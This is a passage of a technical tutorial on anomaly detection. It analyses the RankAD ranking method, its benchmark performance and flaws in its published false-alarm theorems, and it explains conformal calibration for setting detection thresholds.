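where k is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − x‖²/σ²), and σ is its width. Each pair that falls short of the margin adds C to the weight βᵢ of its more normal point and subtracts C from the weight of the other. A pair that clears the margin contributes nothing, and one exactly on the margin contributes some amount between 0 and C. The points whose weights do not cancel to zero are the support vectors, and the detector needs only these to compute g.

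Choosing C and σ doesn't require any anomalies. Qian and colleagues used four-fold cross-validation, training g on three quarters of the nominal data and counting how many preference pairs it got wrong in the remaining quarter. This measures how well g imitates the neighbour ranking, not how well it detects anomalies. If a badly scaled feature has distorted the neighbour distances, cross-validation will favour a g that reproduces the distortion.

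### The nine points again

With K = 2 and m = 3, the nine training points from Step 1 fall into the levels {20.5, 24, 30}, {10, 12, 18} and {13, 14.5, 16.1}, from least to most typical. Each of the three pairs of levels gives 3 × 3 preference pairs, for a total of 27, compared with 36 if every two points formed a pair.

For C = 0.01 and σ = 5, the solution can be worked out by hand, because every pair falls short of the margin and so contributes the full C. Each point in the top level is the more normal one in six pairs and gets a weight of 0.06. Each point in the bottom level gets −0.06. Each point in the middle level wins three pairs and loses three, so its weight is 0. The score is therefore

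g(x) = 0.06 · [ k(13, x) + k(14.5, x) + k(16.1, x) − k(20.5, x) − k(24, x) − k(30, x) ].

The table gives the value in brackets, which has the same order as g.

| Point | Neighbour rank | Level | Learned score | Learned rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4/9 | 2 | 1.36 | 5/9 |
| 12 | 6/9 | 2 | 2.19 | 7/9 |
| 13 | 9/9 | 3 | 2.48 | 8/9 |
| 14.5 | 8/9 | 3 | 2.55 | 9/9 |
| 16.1 | 7/9 | 3 | 2.04 | 6/9 |
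| 18 | 5/9 | 2 | 0.83 | 4/9 |
| 20.5 | 3/9 | 1 | −0.84 | 3/9 |
| 24 | 2/9 | 1 | −1.73 | 1/9 |
| 30 | 1/9 | 1 | −1.26 | 2/9 |
| Test: 27 | 4/9 | | −1.57 | 1/9 |
| Test: 40 | 0 | | −0.02 | 3/9 |

The learned function gets one of the 27 pairs wrong, placing 12 above 16.1. It also corrects an odd result from Step 1, where the point 27 ranked as more typical than 24 only because 27 sits midway between two training points. Its learned rank is 1/9, which makes more sense for a point in the sparse upper end of the data. Qian and colleagues credit this kind of smoothing for RankAD doing better on some data sets than the neighbour ranking it was trained to reproduce.

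The result for 40 is much worse. It is the most isolated point in the table, and the neighbour ranking gave it a rank of 0, but its learned rank is 3/9, so no reasonable level would flag it. The same problem can occur with other data. Every pair adds as much weight to one point as it takes from another, so the weights always sum to zero and some are negative. Far from all the training data, every kernel value is close to zero, and so is g. If the least typical training points have negative scores, as they do here, a remote input ranks above them.

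A wider kernel only moves the problem further out. With σ = 20, the rank of an input at 40 drops to 0, but an input at 60 gets a rank of 2/9, and g now misorders six of the 27 pairs. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem because it only uses pairs of nominal points.

The papers on RankAD do not discuss this failure, but it is easy to test for by scoring a few very remote inputs. One remedy is to give the lowest possible score to any input whose kernel values all fall below some floor, such as 0.1. In the example, the largest kernel value for 40 is 0.018, so it would again rank 0. The floor becomes part of the score, and any score can be turned into a p-value.

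### What the levels do

Quantisation discards the finest distinctions in the neighbour ranking, which are the least reliable, and reduces the amount of training data. Qian and colleagues report that using all pairs often led to overfitting and poor detection. The order of two points with nearly equal neighbour distances is largely due to chance, so a ranker trained to reproduce it learns noise.

Sorting points into levels removes only part of this noise, since points just either side of a boundary still form pairs. The points 16.1 and 12 fall in different levels, although their second-neighbour distances are 1.9 and 2, and they swap places if the averaged distance is used instead. This is the pair that the learned function orders differently from the original ranking, and there is no strong reason to think the original order was right. Sorting into levels also discards the pair 24 and 30,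 whose distances of 6 and 9.5 differ clearly. Qian and colleagues mention an alternative that removes near-ties at the boundaries by keeping only pairs whose ranks differ by at least τ. In the example, τ = 3/9 leaves 21 pairs and drops the pair 16.1 and 12, but it still discards 24 and 30 because their ranks are adjacent.

The reduction in training data is modest. With m levels of equal size, about 1 − 1/m of all pairs remain. For 2,000 points, that is about 1.33 million of the 2.0 million pairs when m = 3, and 1.8 million when m = 10.

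The choice of m also affects the false-alarm levels at which the detector can be used. Qian and colleagues showed this by again drawing 1,000 points from the two-Gaussian mixture they had used to test the one-class support vector machine. They first trained with m = 2 and the boundary at a p-value of 3%. As with the one-class machine, only the outermost contour matched the true density. When they trained with three equal levels, the contours followed the true ones at several heights, including those around the two peaks.

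With two levels and a boundary at 3%, every training pair contains one of the 30 least typical points and one of the other 970. No pair contains two of the 970, so the pairs provide no information about how to order those points. The operator would have to retrain to use any other false-alarm rate. With three equal levels, the comparisons span the whole distribution.

Qian and colleagues conclude that m = 2 is not enough for flexible false-alarm control. However, their comparison changed both the number of levels and the position of the boundary. They did not show results for two levels with a boundary at the median, and they judged the contours by eye.

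Three equal levels are also too coarse where most operators need precision. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 or 0.05 depends on the order of points well inside the bottom third, but the lowest boundary is at a rank of 1/3. The pairs contain no information about that order, so only the smoothness of g determines it. In the nine-point example, g put 24 below 30, although their neighbour distances had the opposite order.

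The consistency theorem for RankAD states that the learned rank converges to the p-value p(η) as the sample grows, but its proof uses all pairs, so it does not directly cover quantised ranks. Qian and colleagues treat quantisation as a computational tool that does not affect the conclusion. That is doubtful when m stays fixed, because a function can satisfy every pair between three levels and still order the points within each level arbitrarily. An operator who wants a false-alarm rate of 0.01 could add boundaries near 1% and 5%, but the ranking would then rely on small groups of points. The papers do not test unequal levels of this kind beyond the two-level example. A poor order in the tail lowers power, but it does not by itself make the false-alarm rate wrong.

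### A sign error in the published algorithm

Anyone who implements RankAD from the later papers should check one formula. In the 2015 paper, Qian and colleagues define the test rank as

(1/n) · #{ i : g(η) < g(xᵢ) },

the fraction of training points that score above the new input. They also tell the reader to flag ranks of at most α. But the preference pairs in the same algorithm teach g to give higher scores to more typical points. Almost every training point scores above an anomaly, so the anomaly's rank is close to 1 and it passes, while the most typical inputs have ranks near 0 and trigger alerts. In the nine-point example, 24 would get a rank of 8/9 and pass, and 14.5, in the densest part of the data, would get 0.

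The error seems to come from mixing two conventions. Earlier in the paper, the pairs put the point with the larger neighbour distance first, which would make g a measure of abnormality and the formula correct. The algorithm then reverses the pairs but keeps the formula. Root and colleagues repeat the error and carry it into their definition of the anomaly region, so the region contains the inputs with the highest scores. The 2014 preprint has the consistent version, given above, which counts training points that score no higher than η. As a quick test, the training point with the largest neighbour distance should have a rank close to 0.

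### Training and test cost

RankAD takes longer to train than K-LPE but less time to run. Training starts with the same pairwise distances as K-LPE, and sorting them adds on the order of n² log n operations. Training then solves the ranking problem, repeatedly if cross-validation chooses the settings. Qian and colleagues considered 13 values of C and 21 of σ. Trying every combination with four-fold cross-validation takes 1,092 training runs, each with about 750,000 pairs when n is 2,000.

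The number of pairs grows with the square of n, and a million training points split into three levels would give over 300 billion pairs. A practical compromise is to compute neighbour distances against the full data set but train the ranker on a few thousand of the ranked points.

At test time, the detector takes on the order of ds + log n operations, where d is the number of features and s the number of support vectors, compared with dn for K-LPE. The speedup depends on how small s is relative to n. In the 2014 preprint, Qian and colleagues trained on 1,500 points from a gamma-ray telescope data set and ended up with 41 support vectors. Testing 4,000 inputs took 0.01 seconds, against 0.42 for aK-LPE. For banknote measurements, also in the preprint, 162 of 500 training points became support vectors, and the time for 872 inputs fell only from 0.078 to 0.031 seconds. When the levels overlap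 heavily, many pairs fall short of the margin and most of the training points can become support vectors, so there is little speedup.

### How well it detected anomalies

Qian and colleagues first tested how much the settings matter, using artificial data for which they could compute the best possible result. The nominal data came from two elongated Gaussians in two dimensions, and the anomalies were uniform over a square around them. They trained on 600 points and tested on 500 nominal points and 1,000 anomalies. With K between 5 and 40 and m between 3 and 10, the AUC was between 0.920 and 0.926. The AUC of the ideal detector, which uses both true densities, was 0.929, and aK-LPE's was between 0.919 and 0.925.

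RankAD thus performed almost as well as the neighbour search it replaces, at least when anomalies were spread out as the method assumes. The settings also seem to matter little here. But a test of this size measures the AUC only to within about 0.01, so the table can't be used to pick the best m. It also doesn't support the warning about overfitting, since m = 10, which keeps 90% of the pairs, did about as well as m = 3.

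Qian and colleagues ran their main experiments on eight public data sets with 3 to 36 features. For each, they drew 2,000 nominal points for training and tested on the anomalies and up to 80,000 of the remaining nominal points. They set K = 20 and m = 3 and averaged the AUC over five runs. The table shows three of the data sets, with the time to test all points in brackets, presumably in seconds. Isolation forest scores a point by how few random splits it takes to separate it from the rest of the data.

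| Method | SMTP | Annthyroid | Forest Cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankAD | 0.934 (1.116) | 0.844 (0.338) | 0.932 (1.748) |
| aK-LPE | 0.900 (11.76) | 0.753 (2.173) | 0.876 (13.41) |
| Isolation forest | 0.869 (5.924) | 0.856 (1.384) | 0.853 (7.239) |
| One-class SVM | 0.751 (1.105) | 0.681 (0.281) | 0.869 (1.638) |

RankAD was 3 to 59 times faster than aK-LPE across the eight data sets, and its AUC was at least as high on every one. It was about as fast as the one-class support vector machine. Isolation forest did better than RankAD on Annthyroid, a set of thyroid records, and RankAD only tied with aK-LPE in AUC on two other sets, so the results don't support the paper's claim of superior performance on all data sets.

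Some of the differences are also less certain than Qian and colleagues suggest. They put the margin of error at 2 to 5% because, they say, every test had at least 500 anomalies. But according to their 2014 table, anomalies make up 0.03% of the 95,156 records in SMTP, which is about 30. With so few, the standard error of an AUC near 0.93 is about 0.03, roughly equal to RankAD's lead over aK-LPE on that data set. The comparison with the one-class machine was also uneven, because they took its settings from an earlier study but chose RankAD's by cross-validation.

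The two versions of the paper also give different values of K, 10 in the preprint and 20 in the 2015 paper, but the AUCs for RankAD and aK-LPE are identical to three decimals. Six of the eight test times for Sricharan and Hero's bipartite method differ between versions in a single digit, such as 1.912 and 7.912 for SMTP. The changes are unexplained, so the bipartite method's speed advantage over aK-LPE, which Step 1 took from the preprint, is uncertain. RankAD's times are the same in both versions.

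### What newer benchmarks show

These experiments are more than ten years old, and many detectors have appeared since. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 detectors on 2,446 tabular data sets. RankAD was not among them, but several closely related methods were. The comparison used the area under the precision-recall curve, which, unlike AUC, depends on how common anomalies are in the test data. The table gives each method's average position among the 14, so lower is better.

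| Method | How it scores an input | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| OutFormer | Network pretrained on many other data sets | 4.84 |
| EGMM | Ensemble of Gaussian mixture densities | 4.88 |
| DTE-NP | Average squared distance to the nearest neighbours | 6.12 |
| LOF | Local density relative to that of the neighbours | 6.20 |
| KNN | Distance to the K-th neighbour | 6.68 |
| DTE-C | Network trained to estimate how much noise an input contains | 6.78 |
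| One-class SVM | Margin from the origin in kernel space | 8.15 |
| Isolation forest | Number of random splits | 9.56 |

Neighbour distances remain a respectable choice, but on this evidence they are no longer the best. As before, averaging them does slightly better than using the K-th distance alone. OutFormer does not need training for each new data set, and Ding and colleagues found it more accurate and faster than the neighbour methods. They also developed OutFormer, so an independent comparison would be welcome.

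DTE-NP and DTE-C are the most relevant pair to compare with RankAD. DTE stands for diffusion time estimation, a method that adds random noise to nominal data and estimates how much noise would explain a given input. Ding and colleagues show that DTE-NP, one approximation of this quantity, ranks inputs in exactly the same order as the average squared neighbour distance. DTE-C replaces the neighbour search with a neural network that sorts inputs into bins by noise level, much as RankAD uses quantised ranks. The small gap between the two in the table suggests that a learned function can replace the neighbour search without much loss. DTE-C also has an advantage over RankAD because it trains on noisy copies of the data, which include examples far from the nominal points, where RankAD's scores fail.

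Neighbour distances do better in other recent work, but the choice of benchmark explains much of the difference. *From Zero to Hero* (2026), which introduced OutFormer, found no statistically significant difference between OutFormer and either KNN or DTE-NP in one comparison. In another, OutFormer beat each of them on 71% of the data sets and lost on 4%. Many earlier studies relied on ADBench, a collection of 57 data sets. Ding and colleagues argue that ADBench's anomalies mostly resemble Gaussian noise spread over all features, the kind that neighbour distances catch best.

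Röchner, Klüttermann and colleagues (2025) show in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection* that a method can rank well on ADBench and still miss anomalies that are easy to find. They scored each input by the fraction of its features that fall outside the middle 90% of the training values. This rule came second of five methods by AUC, ahead of two neural detectors, although the differences were not statistically significant. Yet it cannot detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, which any neighbour method would find easily.

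Neural scorers have not clearly replaced older methods. *ICLAD* (2026) cites several studies in which deep detectors did not consistently beat strong classical ones on tabular data, and *MacrOData* reaches a similar conclusion for networks trained separately on each data set. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) counts nearest neighbours, isolation forest and one-class SVM among the competitive baselines, but notes that most of the recent top performers are neural models trained for the task.

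The training scheme may be the part of RankAD that remains most useful to someone building a detector today, because the preference pairs need only an order, which can come from any source. Qian and colleagues note that other statistics could replace the neighbour distance. EGMM, for example, is accurate but slow in the *MacrOData* tests, so its ranks might be good for training a faster function, though nobody has reported trying this with RankAD.

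### What AUC leaves untested

Like the ROC curves in Step 1, AUC measures only the order of the scores, so a high AUC is no evidence that a detector set to α = 0.01 flags 1% of nominal inputs. The area under the precision-recall curve does not test this either, since it also averages over thresholds. The papers on RankAD report AUCs, ROC curves and running times, but no false-alarm rate measured at a chosen α. Röchner and colleagues observe a similar gap in network security benchmarks, where the consequences of false positives and analysts' workload are given too little weight.

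A detector can also have a high AUC but detect poorly at the false-alarm rates operators use, because AUC averages power over all rates from 0 to 1. A detector that catches no anomalies at rates up to 1%, and all of them at any higher rate, has an AUC of 0.99. On the banknote data, RankAD caught every anomaly only once the false-alarm rate reached about 20%. An operator who can tolerate a 1% false-alarm rate needs to know first whether the threshold set from the training points' ranks gives that rate, and then how much power the detector has there.

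## Step 3: Check what the training ranks alone guarantee

RankAD uses the same nominal points to train its scoring function and to set its threshold. With 2,000 training points and α = 0.01, it flags an input if at most 20 training scores are at or below the input's score, so the cutoff is the 21st-lowest training score. The detector would flag 1% of its training points whatever the scoring function, so that figure is no evidence of its false-alarm rate on new inputs. The papers on RankAD include theorems about new inputs, but these guarantee less than an operator needs.

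### Why the learned rank should approach the p-value

Qian and colleagues argue in their 2015 paper that the learned rank converges to p(η) as the training set grows. The argument has four links:

1. Neighbour ranks put points in order of density. This requires the conditions listed in Step 1, including the positive lower bound on the density.
2. The trained function's risk approaches the lowest possible. The risk is the average slack ξᵢⱼ over all pairs. This requires the penalty on ‖g‖² to fade as the sample grows, but not too fast.
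3. A function with the lowest risk orders points by density. This requires correct preference pairs and a class of functions rich enough to contain the right ordering.
4. The ranks of such a function converge to p-values. This follows from the law of large numbers, as in Step 1, if the density has no flat regions.

The first link holds for any two fixed points of different density. But a larger sample contains more points of nearly equal density, so some preference pairs will be in the wrong order at every sample size, although Qian and colleagues conclude in the 2014 preprint that the pairs are reliable. The proof for averaged distances covers a different procedure from the one in use. In the proof, each ranked point has its own group of reference points, so 2,000 points would yield about 44 ranked points with 44 reference points each.

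The second link restricts the constant C. Dividing the training objective by C and by the number of pairs turns it into the risk plus λ‖g‖², with λ = 1/(2C · number of pairs). The theorem needs λ to go to zero while nλ goes to infinity. Since the number of pairs grows as n², C must shrink faster than 1/n but more slowly than 1/n². Qian and colleagues instead choose C by cross-validation from a fixed list that starts at 0.001, so the theorem does not cover the detector they tested. (The 2015 paper gives λ as 1/(2C), which leaves out the number of pairs.)

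The proof of the third link is by contradiction. If g scored a less typical point above a more typical one, exchanging only those two scores would lower the risk, so g could not have had the lowest risk. This argument works only if the class contains a function with the exchanged scores, or one close to it. A straight line, for example, cannot rank the middle of a normal distribution above both tails. The Gaussian kernel avoids this problem because its combinations can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, provided ‖g‖ is free to grow.

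No function in the class minimizes the risk. Multiplying a function that orders points correctly by a larger constant moves more pairs past the margin, so the risk can get arbitrarily close to zero. It cannot reach zero, because g would then need a gap of at least 1 between almost any two points of different density, which is impossible for a bounded function. A low risk still ensures that g orders most pairs correctly. Each misordered pair has a slack of at least 1, so the share of misordered pairs cannot exceed the risk. If the risk tends to zero, so does this share, and that is enough for g's ranks to approach the p-values of most inputs.

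Any score yields a valid p-value, so a wrong ordering reduces power but doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. For any scoring function chosen before seeing the data, the rank converges to that p-value. However, RankAD fits g to the same points it then uses for the ranks, which could shift the false-alarm rate from the chosen level.

### The bound for finite data

The finite-sample theorem addresses this threat by covering every function that training could have produced. Let tⱼ be the j-th lowest training score. According to Root and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function g in the class and every position j satisfy

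P₀( g(X) < tⱼ − 2γ ) ≤ (j − 1)/n + Δ, where Δ = (2/n) · ( k + 1 + log₂(n/δ) ).

The left side is the probability that a new nominal input scores clearly below the cutoff. On the right, (j − 1)/n is the level (20/2,000 = 0.01 in the example above) and Δ is the error term.

The number k measures how flexible the class is. Two functions count as the same if their scores differ by at most γ at each of 2n points (the training set and an imagined second sample of equal size). The covering number is the smallest number of representatives such that every function in the class lies within γ of one of them at all 2n points, and k is its base-2 logarithm, rounded up. If the operator fixed a single function in advance, k is 0. If k is 100, the class contains up to 2¹⁰⁰ distinguishable functions.

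This simplification introduces the margin 2γ. The detector flags every input that scores below tⱼ, but the theorem covers only those below tⱼ − 2γ, so the bound leaves out false alarms from nominal inputs that score in between. A smaller γ narrows this gap but makes more functions distinguishable, which raises k.

For n = 2,000 and δ = 0.05, log₂(n/δ) is about 15.3. The error term is then about 0.016 for k = 0 and 0.116 for k = 100. An operator who asks for a rate of 0.01 would learn only that the rate is below 0.026 in the first case and 0.126 in the second, not counting inputs in the margin. Even a detector that flags only inputs below the lowest training score has a bound of 0.016, so no choice of cutoff can certify a level of 0.01. For k = 1,000 the error term exceeds 1. Neither the 2015 paper nor Root and colleagues compute k for a trained ranker, so the true figure is unknown. (The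 2015 version of the error term lacks the "+ 1", which makes a difference of 0.001 here.)

Root and colleagues also give a companion inequality for the other end of the ranking. Once the scores are oriented correctly, it gives a lower bound on the false-alarm rate. The 2015 paper dismisses such lower bounds as not meaningful, but they would be useful to an operator, because a detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate that actually runs at 0.1% misses anomalies it could have caught.

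### A gap in the proof

An earlier theorem for the one-class support vector machine covered only the lowest training score. Qian and colleagues' theorem extends it to every position, but their proof does not support this extension. They present the extension as the advance because it would let one trained function serve all levels.

The proof uses a second sample of n nominal points and random swaps between it and the training sample. If the cutoff is the lowest training score, no training point lies below it, but some number r of points in the second sample may. Each of those r points was equally likely to land in the training sample, so the probability that none did is 2⁻ʳ. The logarithms in the error term come from this step. With a higher cutoff, the training sample already has points below it, and swapping one low point for another leaves both counts unchanged. This allows many more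 arrangements, but Root and colleagues still use 2⁻ʳ. The 2015 paper cites the one-class proof for this step.

The general claim is false even for a single fixed function. The function's false-alarm rate varies between training sets with a standard deviation of about √(α(1 − α)/n), which shrinks more slowly than the error term as n grows. With n = 2,000 and the cutoff at the median, the rate exceeds the claimed bound in about 7.6% of training sets, more than the 5% the theorem allows. At α = 0.01, the bound is loose enough to hold for a fixed function when n = 2,000, but when n = 200,000 the rate exceeds it in about 16% of training sets. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality does cover all levels at once for one fixed function, with an error term of 0.027 when n = 2,000. A correct bound for a whole class of functions would generally have to be wider.

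### A claim about accuracy that is too strong

Root and colleagues make a much stronger claim in their Theorem 7. For any tolerance ε, the learned rank differs from the true p-value by ε or more with probability at most

exp( −2nε² ).

With 2,000 training points, the chance of an error of 0.05 or more would be about 1 in 22,000. If this were true, an operator would need to check very little.

The formula is suspicious because it does not contain the number of dimensions. RankAD learns only from neighbour ranks, and the paper's own bound for those ranks has n^(1/5) in the exponent where this one has n. As Step 1 showed, that bound is uninformative even with a million points in each half of the data. The claim also conflicts with known limits on density estimation. The p-value at η depends on the density at η, and for densities with two bounded derivatives, no method's worst-case error in estimating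 the density at a point can shrink faster than n^(−2/(4+d)). In ten dimensions that rate is n^(−1/7), but Theorem 7 would imply n^(−1/2).

The proof replaces one training point, retrains, and wrongly assumes that both the original and retrained functions order their samples exactly by density. If they did, the two ranks of η would differ by at most 1/n, and McDiarmid's inequality would give the bound (with an extra factor of 2, which the paper omits). The proof also takes the average rank to equal p(η) exactly. But the consistency argument gives a correct ordering only in the limit, and Theorem 7 is about finite samples.

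The nine-point example from Step 2 shows that the assumption can fail by a wide margin. With the original training set, an input at 29 has a learned rank of 1/9. If we replace the training point at 30 with one at 6 and retrain with the same settings, the least typical level changes from {20.5, 24, 30} to {6, 20.5, 24}, the negative weight at 30 disappears, and the rank of 29 rises to 3/9. This single replacement changes the rank by 2/9, twice as much as the proof allows.

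### Why training scores can mislead

The same replacement shows why a percentile of the training scores may not match that percentile of the nominal distribution. In the units of the Step 2 table, an input at 30 scores −1.26 when 30 is in the training set and −0.26 when it is not. The input is equally unusual in both cases, and the extra −1 comes from the negative weight that training placed on the point itself.

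In a real detector, this happens to many of the least typical training points, and their scores set the cutoff. New nominal points from equally sparse regions have no weights of their own, so they tend to score higher and pass. The false-alarm rate then falls below α, and power also falls because anomalies lack these weights too. With an extremely narrow kernel, each training point's score is just its own weight, while almost every new input scores about 0, which is above the bottom third of the training scores. At level 0.01, the detector would flag almost nothing. Cross-validation should rule out a kernel that narrow, because the function would order held-out points almost at random, but it does not remove milder forms of the problem. With a wider kernel and thousands of points, each score is a sum over many neighbours, so a point's own weight matters less.

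Other methods can err in the opposite direction, making fresh points look more unusual than the points used for fitting. Thomas and colleagues set the offset of their one-class machine on separate data to prevent overfitting, and they warn that small kernel widths make overfitting worse. The size of the error for RankAD is not known, so an operator has to measure it for their own detector.

### Counting alarms on fresh normal data

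The measurement needs nominal inputs that were not used for training, cross-validation or feature selection. The operator fixes the detector and its threshold, runs N such inputs through the detector, and counts the alarms. If the inputs are independent draws from the nominal distribution, the count follows a binomial distribution with N trials and a success probability equal to the detector's true false-alarm rate.

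This gives an exact interval for the true rate, usually called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 95% confidence, its lower end is the rate at which a count this high or higher has a 2.5% probability, and its upper end is the rate at which a count this low or lower has a 2.5% probability. The table shows three possible results for a detector set to α = 0.01 and tested on 2,000 fresh inputs, where the expected count is 20.

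| Alarms | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0.11% to 0.65% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 0.61% to 1.54% |
| 34 | 1.7% | 1.18% to 2.37% |

With 34 alarms, the whole interval lies above 1%, so the detector raises too many false alarms. With 6, the whole interval lies below 1%, as expected if training has pushed down the lowest scores. A count of 20 is compatible with the requested 1% but doesn't prove it, because the true rate could still be 1.5%.

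A small test can't measure a low false-alarm rate precisely. If 100 fresh inputs produce no alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. Estimating a rate near 1% to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 inputs.

The count can fall outside the expected range even without overfitting. If the scoring function is chosen in advance and the cutoff is set at the 21st-lowest of 2,000 scores, the true rate still varies by chance between about 0.65% and 1.54%. To isolate the effect of reusing the training points, the operator can repeat the whole procedure on several random splits of the data and check whether the average rate differs from α. The rate matters more than its cause when deciding whether to deploy a particular detector.

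The interval is too narrow if the inputs are not independent, for example if a few users supplied most of them. Unnoticed anomalies among the inputs raise the count. If the operator adjusts the detector after seeing the count, they need fresh inputs for the next one. An operator with 2,000 spare nominal inputs would do better to use them to set the threshold, as Step 4 explains.

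## Step 4: Set the threshold with held-out normal data

We can use fresh nominal inputs to set the threshold as well as to check it. Ranking each new input's score against the scores of nominal points that the detector did not train on removes the bias from reusing training points. The false-alarm rate is then at most α on average, for any scoring function and any number of points. Statisticians call this conformal calibration, and the held-out points form the calibration set.

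### The split procedure

The simplest version divides the nominal data in two:

1. Split the nominal data at random into a training part and a calibration set of n points.
2. Build the scoring function s from the training part alone, including the scaling of features and the choice of settings such as K, C and σ. Then freeze it.
3. Compute the score s(xᵢ) of every calibration point.
4. For a new input η, compute the conformal p-value

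   p(η) = (1 + #{ i : s(xᵢ) ≤ s(η) }) / (n + 1).

5. Flag η if p(η) ≤ α.

The last two steps are equivalent to a single cutoff. The detector flags exactly those inputs that score below the k-th lowest calibration score, where k is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 2,000 calibration points and α = 0.01, the cutoff is the 20th-lowest score, one place below RankAD's cutoff in Step 3. Switching from training scores to calibration scores matters far more than this small shift.

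Sricharan and Hero's bipartite method from Step 1 is almost a split procedure, because it finds the ranked points' neighbours in a separate reference set and lacks only the added 1s.

### Why the rate holds

Suppose η is nominal and exchangeable with the n calibration points, meaning that shuffling the n + 1 points does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from the nominal distribution are exchangeable. The scoring function was fixed before any of these n + 1 points were used, so their scores are exchangeable too.

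If there are no ties, the score of η is therefore equally likely to take any place from lowest to highest among the n + 1 scores. In place r, it has r − 1 calibration scores below it, so p(η) = r/(n + 1). The p-value takes each of the values 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1 with equal probability, and so

P( p(η) ≤ α ) = k/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The false-alarm rate is less than 1/(n + 1) below α, as the bounds in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also imply.

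Unlike the theorems in Steps 1 and 3, this argument does not require a smooth density, a limit on the number of dimensions or a bound on the scorer's flexibility. It also holds for a poor scorer, but calibration does not make that scorer better at catching anomalies.

The 1 in the numerator counts the test point itself. Without it, an input scoring below every calibration point would get a p-value of 0, and the detector would raise too many false alarms. With 100 calibration points and α = 0.01, the uncorrected rule flags η when at most one calibration score is as low as η's. A normal input meets this condition in 2 of its 101 possible ranks, so the false-alarm rate is about 2%, about twice the requested level.

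### Ties and small calibration sets

The formula counts calibration scores equal to the test score as if they were lower. This never gives a lower p-value than breaking ties at random would, so the guarantee still holds, but the detector may flag too few inputs. For example, if 5% of nominal inputs share the lowest possible score, a detector at level 0.01 flags almost nothing, as with the neighbour counts in Step 1.

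Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, analyse the standard remedy, which draws a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 for each test input:

p(η) = (A + (E + 1) · U) / (n + 1),

where A is the number of calibration scores strictly below the test score and E is the number equal to it. This p-value is exactly uniform on nominal inputs, with or without ties. In the example, the detector would flag about a fifth of the inputs with the lowest score, or 1% of all nominal inputs. The drawback is that two identical inputs can get different decisions.

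The formula must use the actual number of ties. Deng and Fu also examine a variant that spreads the p-value evenly over the gap down to the next attainable value. This variant is not valid. In an example with three calibration points, a normal input gets a p-value of at most 0.75 with probability 0.763, which exceeds the 0.75 that validity allows.

Without randomisation, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). Nine calibration points cannot give a p-value below 0.1, so a detector at level 0.05 would never flag anything. Level 0.01 needs at least 99 calibration points, and level 0.001 needs 999. Rounding can also push the false-alarm rate below α. With 198 points and α = 0.01, k is 1 and the rate is 0.5%. One more point raises k to 2 and the rate to 1%.

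Randomisation removes the minimum p-value but adds no information about the nominal data. With nine calibration points and α = 0.05, it would randomly flag half of the inputs that score below all nine. Deng and Fu conclude that randomising can produce extra detections but does not generally replace a larger calibration set.

### Exact neighbour ranks without a split

Splitting the data means the calibration points cannot help train the scorer, but a scorer based on neighbour distances does not need the split. The proof above requires the scorer to treat the calibration points and the test point alike, and freezing the scorer beforehand is only one way to ensure this. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* gives the more general condition that the scorer may use these points as long as shuffling them does not change the scoring function.

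The version known as full conformal calibration uses this freedom:

1. Add the test point η to the n nominal points.
2. For each of the n + 1 points, find the distance to its K-th nearest neighbour among the other n.
3. Take as the p-value the fraction of the n + 1 points, including η, whose distance is at least as large as that of η.

In the nine-point example from Step 1, with K = 2, the test point at 40 now gets a p-value of 1/10 instead of 0, and the one at 27 gets 5/10 instead of 4/9. An input at 33 shows why the distances need recomputing. Its second-neighbour distance is 9, but the point at 30 has one of 9.5 before 33 joins the sample, so 33 does not look like the most isolated point. Once 33 joins, the second-neighbour distance of the point at 30 falls to 6, and 33 gets a p-value of 1/10.

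An operator who keeps the original K-LPE distances can get a valid p-value by adding 1 to the numerator and the denominator. A new point can bring a training point's K-th neighbour closer but never push it further away. The stored distances are therefore at least as large as the recomputed ones, so the p-value they give is at least as large as the one from recomputed distances. For 33, the p-value is 2/10. The false-alarm rate thus stays at or below α for any sample size, which the convergence theorems in Step 1 could not guarantee. The same reasoning applies to averaged distances.

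Both versions require K and the distance metric to treat all n + 1 points alike. Scaling each feature by the minimum and maximum of the training data alone breaks this symmetry, because the training points affect the scale and η does not. The operator can fix the scale in advance or include η when computing it.

Recomputing everything takes on the order of n² operations per test input. *Exact Optimization of Conformal Predictors via Incremental and Decremental Learning* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Jaggi, 2021) reduces this to the order of n, after a single preparation step of order n². The method stores the distances from each training point to its K nearest neighbours. A new input changes a training point's score only if it is closer than that point's current K-th neighbour. If the score is the sum of the K distances, the update subtracts the old K-th distance and adds the distance to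 the new input. The result is exact, and the work per input is of the same order as the neighbour search in K-LPE. RankAD has no such shortcut and would need retraining for every test input, so the split procedure suits it better.

The idea of using conformal p-values for anomaly detection comes from Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, who worked on the surveillance of ships and other moving objects. Cherubin and colleagues credit their 2010 work with the summed-distance score. A year later, Laxhammar and Falkman (2011), in *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance*, built a nearest-neighbour detector for movement paths and described its false-alarm rate as well calibrated. Laxhammar and Falkman (2012), in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, give the general algorithm, which adds the new example to the sample, rescores every example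 and breaks ties at random. (They also describe the p-value itself as the probability of a false alarm. That probability is the level, which they call ε.)

Laxhammar and Falkman later developed a split version. *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories* reports that the alarm rate matched the chosen level in tests on vessel paths. The paths had no labels, so this rate includes both true and false alarms.

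### Cross-validation and resampling

Ten-fold cross-validation is a third option, for operators who have too few points to split and a scorer that is too slow to retrain for each input. Each of ten functions scores the tenth of the data it did not train on, so every nominal point can be used for calibration. With 200 nominal points, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, compared with 1/101 if half the points go to calibration.

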